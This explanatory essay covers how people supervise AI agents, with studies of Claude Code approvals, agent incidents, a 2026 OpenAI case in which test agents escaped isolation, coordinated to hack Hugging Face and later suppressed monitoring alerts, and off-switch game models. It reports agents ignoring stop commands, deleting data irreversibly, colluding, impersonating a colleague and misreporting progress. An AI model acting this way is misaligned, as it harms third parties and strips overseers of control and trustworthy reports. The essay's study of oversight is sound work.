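People who use AI agents usually have to decide for themselves when to step in, whereas traders know in advance what fall in prices will halt the market. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming.

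### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic, an AI company, studied the users of Claude Code, its programming agent. After a user types a request, the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This stretch of work is called a turn. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

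At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. With full auto-approval, it acted without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

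Anthropic explains both trends as a change of strategy. New users review each action before it runs, so they can refuse a bad one and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If refusals do not count as interruptions, this change would raise the interruption rate even if people objected no more often than before. But it could hardly explain the whole rise, because users would then have to interrupt about 21% of turns under auto-approval and only 1% otherwise, assuming that all sessions have the same number of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

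The most experienced users in this sample were unusual. All had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the product would have stopped long before that. The figures therefore compare different groups of users and may not show how one person changes with practice.

Many interruptions were also not responses to a failure. Anthropic had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. So a user who interrupts more often is not necessarily better at catching errors.

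*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for Anthropic's new users. After another 45.7% of turns, they used their next message to correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. They therefore objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was working. Objecting afterwards is good enough for code, which a programmer can discard before using it, but too late for an action that has already had effects elsewhere.

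### Stepping in often and stepping in early

A study of robot supervisors seems to contradict Anthropic's findings. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to help if it ran into difficulty. Participants could help only once in each tunnel, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The run then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

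The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. More experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself and acted closer to when the designers thought it needed help. The novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with working alone, but the other groups' interventions did. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help. The novices were nevertheless as confident in their interventions as the experts were in theirs.

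The evidence for these differences is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The study had only five experts, and its analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four.

Even so, the two studies need not conflict, because Anthropic measured how often people intervened and Jiang and colleagues measured how early. Anthropic did not record when the trouble began in each turn, and the robot study allowed only one intervention per run. An experienced supervisor could intervene more often than a novice and still wait longer each time. Approving every action is the earliest possible intervention, since it comes before the action. New Claude Code users relied on it more, partly because of the default settings, so in both studies the less experienced people exercised control earlier.

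Waiting was often sensible in the tunnels because a stuck robot loses only time and may free itself. The experiment did not include a robot about to drive over an edge, where waiting could destroy it.

Experience with a tool also differs from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rates how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. Part of expertise seems to be knowing how to redirect an agent instead of abandoning the task.

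### When approval becomes routine

Approving each action protects users only if they read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Most of the permission requests are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

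Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the loss of attention that Bainbridge described. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk.

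On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In testing, the program blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%.

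Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no rate of needless blocks for the experiment. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, but Anthropic does not say how many of those were justified. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people can look more carefully when a request is less routine, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

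Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The reason is unclear from the survey, but heavy users may hear of more incidents and also face more approval requests.

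### Actions that finish before anyone can stop them

An agent that asks for permission waits for an answer, so the user can take as long as they want to decide. Under full auto-approval, the user's time to step in starts only when the action does. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong files, but cannot recall an e-mail it has already sent.

In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. In the June study, each Claude Code prompt led to about ten actions on average. If the same 0.8% applied there, about one prompt in 13 would lead to an irreversible action. Many of these actions would be harmless, such as sending an ordinary e-mail to a customer. Asking for permission only before irreversible actions would remove more than 99% of the requests, and people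 might read the rest more carefully. But the software would have to recognise an irreversible action before taking it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 reported failures in interactions between people and AI agents from two public databases for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They used a broad definition of an agent, which includes chatbots, and sorted the failures into 12 types that can overlap. In 60 cases, the failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, someone tried to stop the system or transfer control to a person but failed.

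In 54 of the 60 cases where the user had no time to act, the agent led the task and the user's role was to delegate, approve or observe. The same was true in only 17 of the 42 cases where the user tried and failed to regain control. Many of the other 25 involved chatbots that continued after the user objected. The counts cover only incidents that became public, so they don't measure how common each problem is or how much an agent's independence adds to the risk.

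In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a user, a company founder. The founder had ordered a freeze on all changes and learned of the deletion only afterwards. The failure was sudden and left almost no time to step in, so closer watching would have helped only if the founder could have refused the command before it ran.

Wang and colleagues cite the case as an example of insufficient control. The freeze was a typed instruction like any other request, and nothing enforced it. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the command would have failed.

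Another coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS, and its backups, in about nine seconds. It used an access key that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed deletions. To stop the agent in that time, the user would have had to read a command, work out which system it would affect and interrupt the agent. Drivers in the driving studies took over in less than a third of that time on average, but a driver can see the road and has the brake underfoot.

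Extra time to step in does not help if the stop control fails. A director of AI alignment at Meta noticed early that an agent called OpenClaw was deleting the e-mails in her inbox. The harm grew with each deletion, so a working stop control could have saved many of them. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the program there. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 e-mails. An Australian telecommunications company had a similar problem with a program that kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

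Users who regained control usually did so from outside the agent's normal interface. Ending the program or withdrawing the agent's access does not require the agent to obey, unlike sending it a message telling it to stop.

### Errors that stay hidden and advice that gets worse

An agent can also go wrong long before the user sees a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 45-minute run, that would mean an error about 8 minutes in, with no visible symptom for another 30 minutes.

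One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the chat account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A user reading along might have, but an agent produces far more text than most people would want to read. Stopping an agent late also leaves more to repair. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because in the others the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

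The quality of an AI's advice can also decline. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment published by Chong and colleagues in 2022. Its 100 participants chose moves in 30 trials, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after trial 20.

In the ten trials before the drop, 69.6% of this group's final choices were good moves. That fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and was 32.8% in the last five. The players' choices before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, so the problem was the advice, not harder positions. Of the 48 players whose recovery Liu could measure, only four returned to at least 90% of their earlier level.

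A perfect statistician who learned after each move whether the advice had been good would have adapted faster. An adviser who is right 20% of the time gives bad advice four times as often as one who is right 80% of the time. Two bad recommendations in a row therefore multiply the odds of such a drop in accuracy by 16.

None of the five datasets Liu analysed includes a slow decline, and neither the agent studies nor the survey compares one with an abrupt drop, so it remains untested here whether people cope better with one or the other. Detection theory suggests they would notice a slow decline later. If the quality had fallen only from 80% to 70%, each recommendation would have carried, on average, about a thirtieth as much evidence of a change. But following slightly worse advice also does less harm, so an experiment would have to measure both the total number of bad moves and how long people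 took to notice.

### When people check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about when they check its output. People checked less when they were short of time or thought the task was unimportant. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality". Another would not use the AI's output directly in high-priority work. One person stopped looking closely once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

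Much of this fits the idea that users weigh the time checking takes against the harm an error would do, which is small in unimportant work. The comparison fails if the user misjudges the stakes or the chance of an error. Some participants deliberately checked less, but others realised only later that they had not checked enough, one of them because of a citation to an article that did not exist.

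The same researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults made the automatic tests fail. Others were silent, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

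The table shows how far they got with the silent faults.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check of this kind. The largest drop-off was between checking at all and checking something relevant. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. A reminder to check the agent's work would have done little to help people who were already running irrelevant checks.

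Better programmers found more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Long use of an agent may therefore change how people supervise it, as Anthropic found, without making them better at spotting its errors.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, which is too few to measure how fast alertness fades, but the result is a reason for further study.

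### Whether users will adapt

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They dispute the idea that users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They add that people already report trouble staying attentive, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up.

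Newer agents can also need less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But fewer failures give operators less practice at stepping in, as Bainbridge warned.

People adapted in some of the experiments. The chess players partly recovered within ten trials. The programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first half of their session. The researchers then showed them their earlier results, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second half. But Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on. Approving it had no consequences, so nothing taught them to be more careful.

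Feedback may explain much of this difference. If so, users should adapt best to errors that show up soon and can be undone. They would learn little from silent errors and would learn about irreversible ones only after the damage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them, and giving those who miss them a break or more training. This would give people feedback on errors they now never hear about, but they would spend some time dealing with planted errors.

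## OpenAI's response to warnings about its agents in 2026

A company that tests its own agents may run tens of thousands at once, too many for its staff to watch individually, so they learn of trouble mainly from alerts, outages and each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed the first signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

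The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the open internet or with each other.

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account or examine its response. OpenAI also had a stake in how its report presented events. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed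 the company earlier that week.

### The warnings and the decisions

The table uses OpenAI's dates, with times in UTC.

| Warning | What staff decided | Time until they began stopping ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action | 54 days |
| 27 June: a security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 22 days |
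| 4–5 July: agents overload a server until it fails, and responders find signs of an intrusion | Rebuild the server and resume testing on 7 July | 14 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: the security tool raises another alert | Begin stopping the test at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The failure was gradual. An agent posted the first request on a message board on 12 May, and the break-in began on 11 July, so the time budget was about 60 days. Acting in late May would have left a safety margin of about 46 days. Acting on 27 June would have left 14 days, and acting on 5 July just over 5. The last alert came eight days after the break-in began.

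Stopping a single run in May might not have been enough. Much of the activity OpenAI describes from that month took place during training, not testing. The model that later led the break-in was trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, so an effective stop would have had to include training.

### A repair instead of a stop

The server that failed on 4 July supplied the agents with software. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after the team opened a security incident.

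Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed later that day, which may have made the repair look sound. But at 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after testing resumed, an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

The repair restored the server but, like the Lion Air crew's trim corrections, it stopped a symptom of the larger problem for a while without removing the cause. It cleared the old message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report. The repair did not change the model. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often as training went on.

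METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

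### What the stop in July covered

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the test, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

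By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs. That day its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, which helped OpenAI connect the two incidents. Willison (2026), who compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, describes this as the moment the company learned it was responsible.

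Blocking ExploitGym stopped the agents' activity in that test, but the model could still run elsewhere. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July. They stopped training and using the model itself on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

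### Why nobody stopped the test sooner

OpenAI has documented that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although one team had seen a board in May and responders had traced one in June. Clues were similarly scattered among control rooms before the 2003 blackout.

The claim that the combined evidence would have led to a stop is an inference, but a calculation with invented figures shows why it might have. Suppose the probability of serious harm starts at 1% and each of three independent warnings multiplies the odds by four. Someone who knows of one warning should put the probability at about 4%, below the 9% threshold in the first section's example, while someone who knows of all three should put it at about 39%.

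The claim that OpenAI had no clear trigger for stopping is also an inference, though a plausible one. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. After the break-in it announced that it was developing "severity-based escalation triggers", which suggests that the plan had lacked them or that they were too vague. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges instead that OpenAI did not follow its own policies, in which case better rules alone would not be enough.

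OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. This suggests that authority had been unclear, but on 19 July, under the old arrangements, responders began stopping the test within six hours of an alert, which is evidence against unclear authority as the main explanation. On 27 June, the on-call staff also considered stopping and advised against it, seemingly more because they lacked a reason to stop than because they lacked the authority.

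The evidence is weakest for the explanation that cost deterred them. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. It says its later training pause came "at significant cost", but that was a far larger step than halting one test. Cost is an even weaker explanation for the restart on 7 July, because testing had already been interrupted and waiting longer would only have added to the delay. The company may still have given too little weight to the possible harm, much of which fell on Hugging Face.

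Staff may also have become used to such events. According to The Decoder, an anonymous OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of their test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". The Decoder also cites a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. An alert from a hacking test can easily look like part of the test. This would explain both the advice in June and the quick repair in July, but nobody has shown that it influenced either decision.

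### How much depends on hindsight

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI thus conceded in the report that staff had enough information to act, and in the blog post that they made a mistake by not acting. Constantin calls the report's verdict "careful", but the headline of Constantin's article goes further than either statement. An earlier response might not have prevented the break-in, since the repair in early July was one and it failed.

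In late May, the team that saw the message board could hardly have foreseen that hundreds of agents would attack another company together, although the scale of the attack seems more predictable in hindsight. They did not need to foresee it to know that something was wrong, because some agents that were supposed to be isolated had reached the internet without permission. A rule that paused a run whenever this happened would have applied on the first day.

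The caveat applies least to the restart on 7 July, because responders knew by then that agents had taken over a server and could investigate during the interruption. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams argues that OpenAI should have added monitoring once it knew that agents were exploiting the server, and calls the omission "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI added some restrictions before restarting, but acknowledges that these tests lacked the monitors it already used on many training runs and coding agents.

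### The 30-minute rule

Those monitors check an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the break-in. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

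In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show that the alert was false. The responders had traced the June alert to real, unauthorised activity, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert counted as severe. In August, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour belonged at each level of severity, but its list of possible triggers included unauthorised coordination between agents.

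On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. To make pauses quick and complete, OpenAI is building tools that can halt all tests of a given type, or all tests that use a given kind of agent. It is also working on software that ends a test if the staff it pages do not respond, much as an automated car must stop if its driver does not take over. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

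OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have left time to act, but staff had already received the earlier warnings 5 to 46 days before the break-in. Faster detection addresses only part of the problem, and the rules on who must respond and who may approve a restart could matter more. OpenAI also improved the monitors using its knowledge of the incident and then tested them on that same incident, so they might do less well on an unfamiliar failure.

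OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the monitors. If false alarms are common, the rule will cause many needless pauses, or staff may start to dismiss alerts too readily. IANS recommends setting clear thresholds for when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, then isolating the agent and investigating before restoring its access. The advice to investigate first would have applied directly to the July restart.

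### What has emerged since

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A nonprofit had already sued OpenAI on similar grounds (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

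These are allegations, and the phrase "ignored or missed" does not quite match OpenAI's timeline, in which staff noticed the sign on 27 June, investigated it and misjudged it. Bonta also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's published account, its own alert revealed the problem on 19 July, and it learned of the connection to the break-in from its exchange with Hugging Face the next day.

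Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

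In the complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This new figure bears on how sensitive a trigger for pausing should be. If only one in 80 such events led to serious harm, pausing every time would be worthwhile only if that harm were more than 79 times as great as the loss from a pause. The loss from a short pause in one test could well be that small. The proportion is probably higher than one in 80, since Bonta also describes attacks on other organisations, including on foreign government databases of health information.

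In October, according to Boone, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Under the new rules, the 30 minutes begin when an alert pages somebody, so an agent that suppresses the alert can prevent the countdown from starting.

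## Models and laws on when to stop an AI system

An agent that can suppress alerts or disable its off switch can defeat any rule for stopping it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would benefit from leaving the switch alone. In their model, the person at the switch decides before any harm occurs. In many real systems the harm has already started, so the answer changes when the model accounts for delay and the cost of supervision.

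### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it does not know whether a particular action would help or harm them. It moves first and has three options. It can take the action immediately, without giving the person a chance to object. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

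Suppose, with invented figures, that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once.

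Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and free information cannot make a choice worse on average.

The robot has a reason to wait for the person's decision only if it is uncertain of the action's value. If it is certain, it can learn nothing from the decision, and any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason not to wait. The person's decision must also depend on how good the action is for waiting to be worthwhile. If the person pressed the switch at random one time in five, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking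 a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler could not judge a fault in its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

Most people judge better than a toddler but still make mistakes. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err most often when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot's gain from waiting is then

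gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the switch were triggered at random, for instance by lightning, S would be zero and only the loss would remain.

The formula suggests that a designer could protect the off switch by making the robot very unsure of its goal, but this would also make the robot less useful. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and excessive uncertainty reduced its value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

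*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the two assumptions behind the formula are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. The proof for a person who always judges correctly needs neither assumption, so the criticism does not affect it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation of their model: the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. A robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that a machine should not force its own shutdown, just as it should not block one, and that it should keep working effectively until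 somebody stops it.

The game also covers only part of the problem. *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell's slides on the same work, lists the expense of a shutdown and the difficulty of knowing whether it is necessary as "ordinary" engineering challenges. The "extraordinary" challenge is that the agent may try to prevent the shutdown. The ordinary problems were enough to cause disaster with the ship's autopilot, Knight's order router and the Ohio power grid, none of which tried to prevent a shutdown.

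### What delay does to the value of supervision

The robot in the game waits before it acts, like a coding agent that asks for permission, so the person always decides before any harm occurs. Many monitored systems act while the person is still watching and deciding. The following example, which is not in the paper, extends the figures above to such a system. The person needlessly stops a share f of the good actions. When an action is bad, a share d of the harm occurs before the person stops it. Supervision is then worth

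8 × (1 − f) − 6 × d,

where 8 is the expected benefit of good actions (0.8 × 10) and 6 is the expected harm from bad ones (0.2 × 30).

| | No harm before the stop (d = 0) | Half the harm (d = 0.5) | All the harm (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No needless stops (f = 0) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| A quarter of good actions stopped (f = 0.25) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Half of good actions stopped (f = 0.5) | 4 | 1 | −2 |

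Without supervision, the action is worth 2. A person who stops a quarter of the good actions and always stops the bad ones too late to prevent any harm reduces that to 0, which is worse than having no supervision. For supervision to be worthwhile with that many needless stops, the person must prevent more than a third of the harm.

A robot that made this calculation would have a reason to bypass the person. Its designer should instead make the stop faster or have the robot ask first.

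People can usually reduce needless stops by waiting for better evidence, but more harm may occur in the meantime. Suppose that someone who stops the system at the first sign of trouble prevents all the harm but also stops half of the good actions. Someone who waits until halfway through stops only a tenth of them. Stopping at the first sign is worth 4. The value of waiting depends on how the harm develops:

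| How the harm develops | Harm done by halfway | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All of it soon after the first sign | 100% | 1.2 |
| At a steady rate | 50% | 4.2 |
| Slowly at first, growing with the square of time | 25% | 5.7 |

Waiting the same length of time is a serious mistake in the first row but clearly worthwhile in the last. The example treats the signs as equally clear in every row, but a sudden failure is often easier to recognise. When it is, a quick response would cause fewer needless stops than the example assumes.

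### Asking for permission again and again

The off-switch game also ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a long series of decisions in which asking and supervising can each carry a penalty. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person chooses to oversee.

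In Overman and Bayati's model, the person cannot override an agent that acts without asking. They chose this rule to represent systems where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. Safety then depends on the agent's willingness to ask. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by asking less often does not make the person worse off. The main condition is that whenever the agent or the person gains by changing only their own behaviour, a score they share must rise by the same amount. The researchers present the conditions as specifications for designers, and do not assume that existing systems meet them.

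In one test, an agent had a route across a simulated grid, and lava was then placed in its path. The simulated supervisor knew nothing about the destination and picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the supervisor near the lava, the supervisor learned to step in there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. In a more realistic test, language models played both roles, and the agent used software tools. It might, for example, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to reduce safety violations. Neither test included a human supervisor, who might overlook a request or answer too late.

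Asking more often can also make each request less informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) considers an agent that knows whether its proposal is good and a person who does not. In its model, if the agent asks about good and bad proposals alike, the person cannot tell from a request which kind it is, so they must respond to both in the same way. If they shut the agent down each time, they lose the good proposals and also have to handle the extra requests and checks. Claude Code's users faced a similar problem when they had to approve a long run of mostly safe actions.

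### When to take control and when to give it back

Errors in AI systems may also come in clusters, in which case one error is a reason to watch for the next. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* They distinguish false claims about a project from invalid actions, but call both "incidents". In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step.

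In the model, the rate of incidents at any moment is

background rate + (1 − checking effort) × memory of recent incidents.

Each incident adds to the memory, which then fades. Checking, which ranges from 0 to 1, weakens the effect of past incidents but cannot reduce the background rate.

Yan and colleagues analysed 163 sessions by coding agents to see whether real errors cluster. They fitted one model with a memory of earlier errors and one without, then compared them on 78 sessions they had set aside. The model with a memory predicted the timing of errors better. Its likelihood was about 23,000 times as high, but the 90% interval runs from about 20 times to 44 million times. Only 23 of the 52 errors in those sessions followed an earlier one, and on a previous, smaller test set the advantage in timing was not clearly above zero.

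Even if errors cluster, one may not cause another, because a difficult task could produce several separate errors close together. Taking over would still make sense during such a cluster, but checking the agent's earlier claims would do less to prevent further errors than the model assumes.

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which control could pass between a person and an AI. The AI is cheaper to run, but the person can check its work. Each handover carries a fee, and unstable results reduce the score. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy that sets how much to check and how urgently to switch control. The policy receives the times of past incidents, with recent ones weighted more heavily.

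In Yan and colleagues' example trajectory, the policy pushed more strongly toward a human takeover after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and moved closer to returning control to the AI. Higher scores are better. In runs that began under AI control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. In runs that began under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge.

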